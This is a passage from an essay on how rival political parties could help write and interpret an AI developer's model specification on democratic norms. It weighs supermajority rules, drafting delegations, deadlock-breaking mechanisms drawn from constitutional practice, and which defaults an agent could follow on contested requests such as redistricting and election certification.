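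Equal thresholds for changes still favour the existing text. To correct this, Goodin and List propose requiring the same supermajority for every option, including the current one. If no option reaches it, there is no decision. In their example, the state licenses a mild medicine if it is 90% sure the medicine works, bans it if it is 90% sure the medicine does more harm than good, and otherwise allows shops to sell it without official approval.

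An interpretation of a norm that lapsed after four years would come close to this, because nobody could keep it in force just by blocking alternatives. The developer would still need a default to follow between the time one interpretation lapsed and the next was adopted.

### Who should hold the votes?

If delegates are allotted according to election results, a landslide removes the losing party's protection just when it is most likely to need it. A double majority protects both camps whatever their sizes. The developer's staff should have no votes, because even a few could decide a close result.

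Party politicians cast the German and Spanish votes, and they had seats to divide among their parties. Randomly chosen voters from each camp would avoid that problem, but they would need time and neutral advice, or they might follow whichever campaign reached them first.

The rules must also specify whether absent members count. If only those present count, five of B's 44 delegates could approve a text at a meeting that only nine attended. If absent members count too, B can block a text by staying at home. *Absolute Majority Rules* (Vermeule, 2007) favours counting all eligible members in many situations, because a minority then can't use tactics to defeat the majority. This seems right for a small body of paid delegates, but in a survey of thousands of voters it would count everyone who ignored the invitation as an opponent.

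### Capture by a blocking minority

A group that can block changes but not pass them can keep an existing text it likes, or demand something in return for its consent. Under the double majority, whoever controls 22 of B's 44 delegates can stop any change, even one that all of A and the other half of B support.

Larger bodies are harder to capture this way. With 1,000 voters drawn from B, an organiser would need 500 of them instead of 22. Size helps less against a public campaign like the one against Brosius-Gersdorf, which can reach thousands of people as easily as dozens. Publishing the text and its worked cases early would at least give people time to check the campaign's claims about them.

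Before choosing a rule, a developer should ask who gains if nothing passes. The PP had an incentive to wait because the old council stayed in office. If agents draw any lawful map until a limit passes, the party that controls more state legislatures has the same incentive to block a limit on redistricting between censuses. It can keep asking for better wording without having to defend the practice in public.

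A supermajority requirement is also fragile if a simple majority can repeal it, as Sánchez threatened to do in part. A developer that promised a double majority could cancel the promise after a result it disliked. Its contract with the delegates should therefore require the same double majority to change the voting rule. This would also protect the procedure if it were captured, so the contract should lapse after a fixed term, perhaps five years, unless both camps renew it.

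## How could rival parties help write a model's specification?

Panels and delegates can only accept or reject an existing draft, and so far the people writing the drafts have worked for the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked outsiders for views on their specifications, but no developer is known to have given rival political parties a formal role in writing one.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback among the reasons for revisions, but describes no role for political parties.

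### What OpenAI asked the public

OpenAI invited comments on the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024. The form stayed open for two weeks, and the company promised to publish a response, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI posts Model Spec revealing how it wants AI to behave*. By February 2025 OpenAI had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, though it conceded in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that these did not yet reflect broad perspectives. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a larger attempt to incorporate people's preferences into the text itself.

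OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had picked because the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their ranking in writing, but OpenAI did not ask them to read the Spec. Three answers represented different realistic opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

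OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI warns that a different model might interpret the same sentences differently. The figure is also an average over all participants, so it could hide a partisan split. If four fifths of the participants belonged to one camp and agreed with the model 90% of the time, the average would be 80% even if the other camp agreed only 40% of the time. OpenAI was looking for preferences that the whole crowd shared, so participants did not vote as camps. With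 only about 330 Americans in the study, OpenAI would have had few rankings from either party on any one political prompt.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning rankings into wording. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed edits to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed edits, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported the edits. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they approved of the final proposals.

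OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, describes three of their decisions. They adopted a clarification that the model may write political content for a broad audience on any subject, including a particular politician, party or campaign. Many participants also wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences, but the reviewers rejected this because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. They deferred allowing erotica for adults, which also had wide support, until the company had worked out safeguards.

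In its notes on the September 2025 revision, OpenAI credited the process with several improvements. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) contains the clarified sentence on political content. It still restricts erotica and bans content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. Under this version, the agent in the second test case could write a speech supporting the court bill for a general audience, but not posts that play on the fears of voters under 25. OpenAI's separate usage policies also prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, so a party that had helped write the Spec could still have its request blocked by policies it did not help write.

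OpenAI was probably right not to allow tailored political messages. Participants considered one prompt at a time, and as OpenAI points out, this does not require them to consider what happens when millions of people receive personalised persuasion. But both American parties rely on targeted messages, and OpenAI set a rule that affects their campaigns without giving either party a vote.

OpenAI also said that public input was less likely to change a rule the higher the rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy. The public therefore has the least influence over the firmest limits, which would surely include a limit on helping someone take power illegitimately. Parties would need a say in a rule's rank as well as its text, because rank can matter as much as wording. When OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026, Mowshowitz found it similar in philosophy to the old one, but the rule on controlling an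 agent's side effects had dropped from root level to user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. For now, Constantin reports, OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new version's balance.

### Anthropic's consultations

Anthropic ran a more ambitious experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot using Polis, the consultation tool used to find statements that different groups approve of. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, trained a small model on it, and compared this model with one trained on the company's own constitution. The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The models were about equally capable, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias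 on a standard test of social stereotypes.

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and Anthropic left out statements that divided them. One such statement would have had AI put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another was close to the opposite. Omitting divisive statements is a sensible way to write chatbot rules that most people can accept, but it would also exclude redistricting, court seats and election certification before any party had argued about them.

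Anthropic used only one principle from the public's constitution, on disability rights, in the Claude 3 models it released to users in 2024. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes that the company's own 2023 principles came from sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service.

For the much longer constitution of January 2026, Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and it planned to consult more people in fields such as law, philosophy and theology. Such experts can identify bad arguments, but nobody elected them to represent a party, and Anthropic chooses whom to ask. Andy Hall, a political scientist, objected on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can also rewrite it, which more consultation of this kind would not change.

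Opening the process to politics is also risky. A member of a working group on AI constitutions warns in Lawfare that biased actors could capture these constitutions or bend them towards political interests, and says that how to involve the public is still unresolved.

### Pressure from governments

Governments already try to influence what models value, but a government represents whichever party won. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma that a neutral model must not favour. Developers can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as their specifications and system prompts. If a developer breaks the terms and loses the contract, it may have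 to pay for the removal of its model.

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies in memorandum M-26-04 to write these principles into their contracts and to update their procedures by March 2026. McMullan and Frazier describe other developments up to August 2026, including a similar bill in Congress, another that passed the Iowa House, and actions by the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. Meanwhile, Illinois, Colorado and New York City, all governed by Democrats, have laws against AI discrimination in employment decisions. Each of these measures may be defensible, but none needed the other party's agreement.

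McMullan and Frazier argue that the First Amendment would stop either party from dictating a specification's values by law. They consider several arguments a government could make in reply. It could say that a specification is part of a machine, though written in English, because courts allow more regulation of computer code when a law targets what the code does. They think this might work for a clause on medical advice but not for one that expresses a company's values. The government could also call the document advertising, which has weaker protection, but a specification does much more than propose a sale. National security is a stronger ground, and might justify a small core of compulsory safety rules, with developers free to write the rest.

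Few scholars have examined the question. If McMullan and Frazier's argument is right, it also limits what a well-meaning legislature could do to involve both parties. A law that made a developer print each party's objections beside its text would closely resemble Florida's right-of-reply law for newspapers, which the Supreme Court struck down. In 2014, a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule that made companies publish whether certain products were "conflict free", and a compulsory "contested" label on a clause could fail for the same reason. The government could probably require a developer to disclose whether it had consulted the parties, since that is a plain fact, but the consultation itself would have to be voluntary.

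The government has more freedom as a customer, but that freedom has limits. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups to adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of funding to fight AIDS. By that reasoning, officials may set terms for the models they buy but not for what a developer publishes for everybody else. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a developer that trains one model for all its customers will want one specification for it. Officials could therefore gain control of a specification through a contract, with no statute to challenge. A developer can make this harder by keeping rules for government customers in a separate public document and by publishing any contract term that affects the main specification.

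### Comments and their answers

The least demanding option for a developer would be to invite public comments and commit to answering them. American agencies make most of their rules this way. They publish a draft, take comments and must respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down the rule if they do not. A developer could do the same with each proposed interpretation of a democratic norm, and promise to answer every distinct objection in writing. This would guarantee each party an explanation but no influence over the decision. A court would not enforce the promise unless the developer had put it in a contract.

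Comment periods also attract fake comments. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million supporting the repeal, and a college student who opposed it had submitted 7.7 million under invented names. Language models have since made fake comments cheaper to produce and harder to spot.

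A developer should therefore answer each argument regardless of how many people sent it. That protects the procedure from organised groups, but the developer could still control it, because the developer decides what to put out for comment and what counts as an answer.

### Drafting together

Matched delegations would give the parties much more influence. Each party would send the same number of drafters, and a clause would go into the draft only if both delegations accepted it.

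Spain's 1978 constitution shows that rivals can write a text together under great pressure. Three of its seven drafters belonged to the governing centrists, and the Socialists, the Communists, the right-wing People's Alliance and the Catalan nationalists had one each. The Socialist drafter walked out in March 1978 in a dispute that involved education and the Church, and in May negotiators from the two largest parties settled many of the remaining clauses in private. That December, 88% of voters approved the constitution, and it is still in force.

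The Basque Nationalist Party had no drafter of its own for Spain's 1978 constitution. It asked its supporters to abstain in the referendum, and fewer than half of Basque voters took part. Having only delegations from the two main American parties draft a model's specification would likewise leave out everyone else.

Spain's drafters also got past some disputes with wording that each side could read in its own way. The article on education, for instance, protects both the freedom to run schools and the state's role in overseeing them. Spain set up a constitutional court that could later decide what such clauses meant. An AI developer that accepted similar wording would leave the model to decide what it meant.

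OpenAI considers a rule substantive enough if one reader can apply it to a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. Delegations from rival parties could use one reader from each party and send a clause back for redrafting whenever the two disagreed. OpenAI's drafters were pleasantly surprised by how often they reached real consensus once they had written down the tradeoffs precisely. Rival parties would find this harder, since OpenAI's drafters share an employer.

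The developer could capture the drafting group by inviting agreeable people, or by writing the first draft and omitting awkward subjects. Each party should therefore name its own drafters, and either delegation should be able to add a subject. Party organisations are suited to drafting because they know what their supporters will object to. They should not give final approval, for the same reasons that party officials make poor members of a review panel, so randomly chosen voters from each camp would still have to approve the text.

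Threats are harder to deal with. The delegations may be the same size, but the governing party's drafters have allies in government who award contracts, hold hearings and open investigations, and they may never need to mention this. A developer could publish a log of its contacts with officials during drafting and keep the staff who negotiate government contracts out of the drafting sessions. These measures would expose clumsy pressure, but probably not a private remark to the chief executive.

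### Objections and labels

A developer could also publish each camp's written objections beside the text. This needs no agreement, so it cannot deadlock. California's official voter guide prints arguments for and against each ballot measure, with rebuttals. In a specification, each party might get 300 words next to a clause it opposes. If the agent refused an aide's request, the aide could then see whether their own party accepted the rule, and later drafters would know what to fix.

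The objections would not be binding, however, and a developer could print them for years without changing its specification. It could also print a mild critic's objection instead of the one the party would have sent, so the party must choose who writes it. Parties could also abuse the space by filling it with campaign slogans or warnings about what will happen to the company after the next election.

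A "contested" label gives readers less information than a written objection but is easier to see. Each clause goes to a vote, and if it fails to win more than half of either camp, the developer marks it as contested. Readers then know that the clause is the company's own view and lacks the acceptance that a democratic norm needs. Such a label would fit OpenAI's stated aim for its Spec to sharpen disagreements and not hide them behind agreeable language.

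A party loses almost nothing by voting no, so one that disliked the developer could have every clause marked contested. The developer could bundle a disputed rule with several popular ones so that the whole clause passed. Separate votes on worked cases would make bundling harder. Marking a clause contested should not by itself change how the model behaves, because if the model followed contested limits less strictly, a party could weaken any limit it disliked by voting against it.

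Finally, the parties could give up on a shared text. OpenAI's 2025 study mentions future work on multiple defaults that reflect different perspectives and values, and Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, two scholars whom McMullan and Frazier cite, favour many different AI constitutions on top of a common core. This approach suits matters of taste and many policy questions, but not norms about power, because the people those norms affect are mostly on the other side. If each party had a model that followed its own reading of the redistricting norm, the aide would get the map, and voters of the other party would have to live in the districts.

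### Drafting a rule on redistricting

Suppose a developer invites four drafters from each party to write the specification's interpretation of democratic norms. They start with specific requests because, if they started with principles, they would soon agree that an AI should "respect fair maps" without settling which requests it should fulfill. Each delegation writes down its answers before seeing the other's. In the first test case, a legislative aide asks for a mid-decade electoral map that favors the aide's party. The answers in this example are invented.

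| Request to the agent | Republican drafters | Democratic drafters |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how many seats each party would win under a proposed map | Help | Help |
| Redraw the districts after a court has struck down the old ones | Help | Help |
| Write a statement that falsely denies a map was meant to help one party | Refuse | Refuse |
| Redraw in mid-decade for party advantage, before any other state has done so | Help | Refuse |
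| Redraw in mid-decade for party advantage, in response to another state | Help | Help |

The first three answers can go straight into the draft and, though modest, they affect the test case. An aide who gets a map from the agent, or from anyone else, can't use the agent to deny the map's purpose, and the other party can get an estimate of the map's effects.

The drafters disagree about redrawing a map first, so that clause is contested. They agree on an exception for maps drawn in response, which is more worrying because almost any new map can now pass for a response. The exception would therefore cover nearly every request, and both parties' professionals might be quite happy with that.

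The two-reader test should expose the problem. Both readers consider a request from a Republican aide who cites California's new map. The Republican reader calls the request a response. The Democratic reader replies that California was itself responding to Texas, so the aide's party acted first. The clause goes back to the drafters, who might limit a response to maps drawn within two years of a named state's action that gain no more seats than the other side gained. They would still have to agree on which states count and which gains have already been offset.

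If the drafters agree on the clause, it then goes to voters from each camp, who may be less forgiving. When Bright Line Watch asked in September 2025 without naming the parties, slightly fewer than half of Republicans approved of redrawing districts in response, so the clause could easily fail among them. It would then be contested too, even though its drafters agreed on it.

The developer would have settled answers to three requests and contested answers to two, including the one the aide actually made. It could be tempted to publish only the settled answers and announce that the parties had agreed on redistricting. It should have to publish all five requests with both delegations' answers, the voters' results and each party's objections, so that anyone can see what remains in dispute.

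## What should an AI do when the parties cannot agree?

Some requests will stay contested however well the drafters work, and an agent still has to do something when, for example, a legislative aide asks it for a district map. What it does in such cases is the default. The parties will know the default before they vote, and a party that likes it has little reason to accept anything else, so the default also affects whether they reach an agreement.

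### Who gains from blocking

The political scientist Krehbiel used this idea in *Pivotal Politics* to explain why the US Congress so often leaves policy unchanged, even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. A bill may need more than a simple majority to override a president's veto or end a filibuster, a delaying tactic in the Senate. If the members whose votes are needed to reach that larger majority prefer the existing policy, it stays.

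A simpler version has two parties, each with a veto. A scale from 0 to 10 measures how much an agent helps the county board member who wants to postpone certification. At 0 the agent refuses everything, and at 10 it prepares whatever the member asks for, including a statement that presents unproven allegations as fact. Party A wants 3, party B wants 7, and each prefers whatever is closer to its own number.

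If the default is 5, the parties cannot agree to move it, because 4 would make B worse off and 6 would make A worse off. The same is true of every default between 3 and 7, a range called the gridlock interval. A default of 9 is different because both parties think it is too high. B's preferred point is 7, two points away, so B will accept anything from 5 to 9, and A will accept any of those too.

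| Default | A's distance from it | B's distance from it | What both would accept instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | Anything from 0 to 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | Nothing |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | Anything from 5 to 9 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | Anything from 4 to 10 |

At 4, A gains from blocking agreement because it is nearly satisfied, while B is three points from what it wants and can do nothing about it.

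It also matters who makes the proposal. Lecture slides from the University of Georgia explain that a veto guarantees a party only that the result will be no worse for that party than the default. If the default is 9 and A writes the proposal, A can ask for a point just above 5. If B writes it, B can ask for 7, and A will still agree.

The developer therefore has to choose between a default in the middle, which treats the parties equally but leaves them nothing to bargain over, and an extreme default, which gives both a reason to make a deal but on terms that favour the party nearer to it. Polarisation makes deals harder by widening the gridlock interval. If A wanted 1 and B wanted 9, the interval would run from 1 to 9, and the parties could not agree to change even a default of 9. According to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, a legislature's output depends on the width of this interval.

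Real parties may reject a good deal because the quarrel wins them votes, and their positions on a norm may not fall along a single line. Krehbiel's theory is also about Congress, whose members bargain over many bills at once. But we don't need precise numbers to see that the party closer to the default loses less by waiting.

### Five defaults for an agent

An agent could keep to the last interpretation both camps accepted, or follow the law as courts have stated it. It could decline to act. It could describe both readings of the norm and leave the act to people. Or it could take only reversible steps.

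The table shows whom each default favours in the three test cases. The entries for the last agreed interpretation rest on the assumption that the old text forbade help with redrawing districts early, allowed drafting a court bill but not campaigning for it, and allowed delaying certification as long as the legal deadline was met.

| Default | New districts | Court seats | Delay in certifying |
|---|---|---|---|
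| Last agreed interpretation | Legislature's minority | Bill's opponents, mostly | Board member, until the deadline |
| Law as courts have stated it | Legislature's majority | Senator's party | Board member, if silence means permission |
| Decline | Legislature's minority | Bill's opponents | Apparent winner |
| Describe both readings | Legislature's minority, less strongly | Bill's opponents, slightly | Apparent winner |
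| Reversible steps only | Legislature's majority | Senator's party on the draft, opponents on the campaign | Board member, modestly |

**The last agreed interpretation** has the best claim to consent, because both camps once accepted it. Before the first agreement there is no such text, so the developer's own wording would apply. An old text can also stay in force after the camps no longer agree on it. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe's member states, found a similar problem in Hungary in 2012. Hungary's prosecutor general served a nine-year term but stayed in office until parliament elected a successor by a two-thirds vote. A Council of Europe collection of the Commission's opinions includes its warning that one third of the members plus one could keep the prosecutor in office indefinitely.

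Yet the Commission has also recommended letting the judges of Montenegro's constitutional court stay past the end of their terms until parliament replaces them, according to Human Rights Action's *Venice Commission* (2026). A court without enough judges cannot decide anything, so an overstaying judge may be better than a vacancy. An AI agent doesn't have this problem, because it can act without an agreed interpretation. The old text could reasonably stay in force for a year while the parties negotiate, but not indefinitely.

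**The law** has the advantage that the developer did not write it. But all three test cases concern conduct that the law leaves open, and under this default the agent would help with anything the law does not forbid. The developer would need a second default for such cases. A party that controls the legislature could also change the agent's behaviour by passing a statute.

**Declining** keeps the AI from contributing to an abuse, but it favors one side when only the other needs help. If the agent refuses to work on delays for either party, the apparent winner in the county loses nothing, because the board will normally certify the count anyway, while the board member needs three documents within days. Refusal also hurts people without staff more than people with staff. A national party can hire someone to draw a map, but a county board member may not have a lawyer, even for a well-founded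 demand for records.

**Describing both readings** gives people information and leaves the responsibility with them. How much it helps depends on how hard the remaining work is. A speechwriter in the senator's office could turn a good summary of the arguments into a speech the same afternoon, but the legislative aide who needs a redistricting map would get only an essay, which is close to a polite refusal.

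Reversible steps work best in the certification case. The agent could draft the demand for records and a motion to postpone the vote by two days, if the new date is before the deadline. It would not write the public statement, because nobody can fully take back an accusation of fraud. As the deadline approached, even a short delay could become irreversible, but both parties could work out in advance when that would happen.

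The idea is weaker in the other two cases. The agent could draw a draft map because it is only a file, but drawing the map is most of the work of redistricting. After an election in the new districts, the winners may vote on the next map. Congress could later remove Supreme Court seats, but it could not dismiss the justices who held them.

No default is neutral in all three cases. For certification, reversible steps within the law seem the least bad choice, because they let the board member look for evidence without letting a delay decide the election. For districts and court seats, the same default mostly helps whoever holds power. A developer should therefore set a separate default for each class of request and publish in advance whom it expects each default to favour.

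The parties could vote on the defaults too, but that vote could also deadlock, so somebody has to set the first one.

### Ways out of deadlock

The Venice Commission has spent years advising parliaments that cannot agree on judges and prosecutors. Its *Kompilácia stanovísk a správ Benátskej komisie týkajúcich sa kvalifikovaných väčšín* (2018), a Slovak translation, includes excerpts on the subject. The Commission generally favours requiring a supermajority for these posts, combined with what it calls an anti-deadlock mechanism, a procedure for when nobody gets enough votes. It thinks this mechanism works best when neither the majority nor the minority wants to use it.

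It also warns against making the mechanism for breaking deadlocks too easy to use. The majority should not be able to trigger it by making proposals that are bound to fail. The mechanism also should not prevent every deadlock, since a deadlock may show that the country needs political change.

**Lower thresholds.** A later round of voting can break a deadlock by requiring fewer votes, but if the majority can win that round alone, it has no reason to compromise in the earlier one. For this reason, when Montenegro was choosing a rule for its constitutional court in 2013, the Commission preferred a second round requiring three fifths to one requiring an absolute majority.

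That rule did not prevent a deadlock. Montenegro's parliament failed to fill the vacancies in July and October 2022, and from 20 September the court had only three of its seven judges, too few to decide cases. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Opinion on the Law on Amendments* (2022) attributes the deadlock to the parties' unwillingness to compromise. Institut Alternativa, a Montenegrin research group, reports that it took almost six months and six attempts to get the court working again. A lower threshold either leaves the opposition with a veto, so the deadlock can continue, or takes the veto away.

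A deadline helps only if something happens when it passes. Under the Montana Constitution's *Article V, Section 14* (2021), party leaders in the legislature name four members of the redistricting commission, and those four have 20 days to choose a fifth as chair. If they fail, the state supreme court chooses. Each side therefore has to weigh a compromise candidate against the court's choice, and a side that expects the court to favor it will wait for the deadline to pass.

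Deadlines can also be too short. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, cited the Commission's advice against rigid time limits when it commented on a draft constitutional amendment in June. An AI developer could allow several months for each interpretation.

When the parties cannot agree, the decision can pass to another body. Germany amended its constitution in December 2024 so that a blocked election to the Federal Constitutional Court can move to parliament's other chamber. The Bundestag's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024), kept the two-thirds requirement for election. Hamenstädt's *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* reports that a large cross-party majority approved the amendment.

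A companion bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetzes und des Untersuchungsausschussgesetzes* (2024), sets the timetable. The chamber responsible for a seat on the Constitutional Court has two months to fill it. If it fails, the court proposes candidates, which should take about a month, and the chamber then has another three months. After that, either chamber may fill the seat, whichever elects a judge first. The responsible chamber cannot delay the process by failing to ask the court for names, because the court may propose them without a request.

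This can work because the two chambers have different members, so a party with a third of the votes in one may have far fewer in the other. In 2025 the Bundestag ended its dispute over three judges by itself, so that dispute did not test the new rule.

A second group of voters, drawn by lot from each camp, could vote on a blocked AI text under the same double majority. They might well approve it if a few organised delegates had caused the deadlock, but would probably, and rightly, reject it if one whole camp disliked it.

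Albania's solution is quicker but less balanced. Its Assembly chooses some constitutional judges from three candidates by a three-fifths majority (Venice Commission, 2020). If it fails to choose, the seat goes to the candidate an appointments council ranked first. A minority that likes this candidate therefore has a reason to block the others.

**Rankings and a random draw.** If no map wins enough votes on Michigan's redistricting commission, the Michigan Constitution's *Independent citizens redistricting commission for state legislative and congressional districts* lets each of the 13 commissioners submit one map. Each commissioner then ranks all the maps. With 13 maps, a first choice gets 13 points and a last choice gets one.

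The map with the most points wins, provided that at least two commissioners from outside its author's party rank it in their top half. A map by an unaffiliated member needs that ranking from two commissioners in the major parties. If no map qualifies, the secretary of state draws one at random from those submitted. If each commissioner submitted one map, each major party would have a 4 in 13 chance that one of its members' maps was drawn.

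The ranking stage protects the parties less than the ordinary vote does. The two required supporters from outside the author's party can both be unaffiliated, so a Democrat's map could win even if every Republican ranked it last.

The random draw is more useful as a threat. Suppose each party's loss grows with the square of its distance from the result, as it does for voters in Graham and Svolik's model. A coin toss between 3 and 7 then gives each party an average loss of 8, since it loses either nothing or 16. If they settle at 5, each loses only 4. Both would accept anything between about 4.2 and 5.8 to avoid the toss. Unlike the ranges that a default of 0 or 9 produces, this range favours neither side.

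The result depends on the parties disliking risk. If each party's loss were proportional to the outcome's distance from its preferred position, the toss and the midpoint would give it the same expected loss, and the threat of a toss would have no effect.

Major League Baseball has used **final-offer arbitration** in salary disputes since the 1970s. The player and the club each name a figure, and if they cannot settle, the arbitrators must pick one of the two. Because the arbitrators cannot choose a figure in between, a party that makes an extreme demand risks losing. For example, if the arbitrators think 5 is fair and party B asks for 6, party A loses by asking for 3 but wins by asking for 4.5.

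The method brings back an arbiter, but one who can choose only between two texts. New Jersey's tie-breaker made a similar choice between the parties' congressional maps in 2021. Legal texts are also harder to compare than salaries, because a party can put one extreme clause in an otherwise moderate draft.

**Expiry.** The Venice Commission's 2019 checklist on relations between majority and opposition mentions Italy, where an emergency decree lapses unless parliament confirms it within 60 days. Italian governments got round this by reissuing lapsed decrees until the Constitutional Court restricted the practice in 1996. An AI developer could likewise keep reissuing a "temporary" interpretation, so its rules should forbid it to reissue a lapsed one without a vote. Expiry also achieves little if the party that liked the interpretation is just as happy with whatever applies after it lapses.

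A coin toss or an arbitrator can settle the text of a norm but can't secure the acceptance the norm needs, so both are better suited to choosing a temporary default than to adopting an interpretation. A deadline followed by a vote in a second group still requires consent, so it can be used to adopt an interpretation.

### A party that rejects the norm

All these methods depend on each party wanting some version of the norm. But suppose a party decides its officials may stay in office after losing an election whenever they believe the other side cheated, whatever the courts have ruled. Under a double majority, that party's members could veto every interpretation that would stop an AI agent from helping those officials, so the norm's main opponents would control its enforcement.

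A norm that a major party rejects may no longer be a norm, since norms bind through shared acceptance. A strict defender of cross-partisan agreement might conclude that the AI then has no norm left to respect.

The usual answer is a floor, a small set of limits outside the procedure that no party can veto. The best argument for these limits is that the procedure cannot work without them. People can accept losing one vote because they may win the next, but there may be no next vote if an AI agent helps somebody cancel an election or falsify its result. In its checklist, the Venice Commission similarly says of parliaments that changes to the rules should keep open what the American legal scholar John Hart Ely called the "channels of political change", so that the minority can later become the majority.

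Germany's constitution has a floor of this kind. Its drafters had seen the Nazis use elections and parliament to end democracy, and they barred any amendment to certain principles, including democracy itself. The political scientist Karl Loewenstein, who had fled Germany, argued in 1937 that democracies must be willing to restrict movements that use democratic rights to destroy them. He called this "militant democracy".

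One objection to a floor is that somebody has to write and apply it, which brings back the arbiter. After the 2020 presidential election, for example, many Republicans believed they were preventing the election from being stolen. To apply a rule against helping anyone overturn an election, a model would have had to decide who was right. In Los Angeles, opposing camps could not agree on a correction even when the county had published the numbers.

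A floor can also be opposed on principle. The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen argued in 1932 that a democracy that tries to maintain itself against the will of the majority has stopped being one. Each party would also be tempted to add its favourite norms to the floor, where the other could not vote on them.

A floor that people can amend may not hold either. Hungary's Fidesz party and its allies adopted a new constitution in 2011 with their own two-thirds majority. The Venice Commission's *Joint Opinion on the 2020 Amendments to the Electoral Legislation* warns that a two-thirds requirement fails in its purpose when a coalition has the votes and doesn't seek agreement with the opposition. After Fidesz lost power in 2026, the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, planned an amendment to remove the president, Tamás Sulyok. Magyar said that a visiting Commission delegation had not criticised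 the plan, according to Telex's *Venice Commission delegation voiced no criticism of constitutional amendment to remove President* (2026). The amendment can be seen as repairing the constitution or as another majority using the constitution against its opponents.

It would be absurd for an AI to help cancel an election just because one party had vetoed the rule against it, so some minimum rules should apply even when the parties disagree. But whoever writes those rules becomes an arbiter, so the rules should leave as little as possible for that arbiter to decide.

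One way to define the floor is to list forbidden acts instead of aims. The floor could forbid an agent to falsify a vote count, send voters to the wrong polling place, threaten election officials or help an official defy a final court order to certify a result or leave office. It would not contain a general ban on "undermining democracy". This floor would not forbid the conduct in any of the three test cases, which suggests that it is not too strict. Parties still disagree about those cases in good faith, and a floor that settled them would replace the procedure it is meant to protect.

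A majority of voters in each camp could approve the list during a quiet period. Removing an item would take the same double majority, so a party that later turned against a limit could not remove it alone. The limits should not expire like other interpretations, because that party could then just wait for them to lapse. This binds people to an agreement that their camp has since abandoned, which is a real drawback and another reason to keep the list short. If one camp refused to approve even this list, the developer would have to impose it and admit that it was acting as an arbiter.

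Relying on final court orders spares the developer from judging disputed facts about an election. This approach fails if a party has captured the courts, which opponents of the bill in the second test case fear.

For norms above the floor, a developer could require a constructive veto, under which a party could block an interpretation only by proposing another that applied equally to officials of both parties. This follows Germany's rule that the Bundestag can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor. Our imagined party would have to write down that an agent may also help its opponents stay in office after they lose. Some of its own voters might object to that, but a party that never expected to leave office would not mind giving its opponents the same permission.

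Finally, the developer could publish a list of the kinds of request its agents refuse under the floor, without naming users, and let people from both parties check whether the refusals match the list. That would make it harder to expand the floor unnoticed. It would not stop a determined party from using another developer's model or running one on its own computers.
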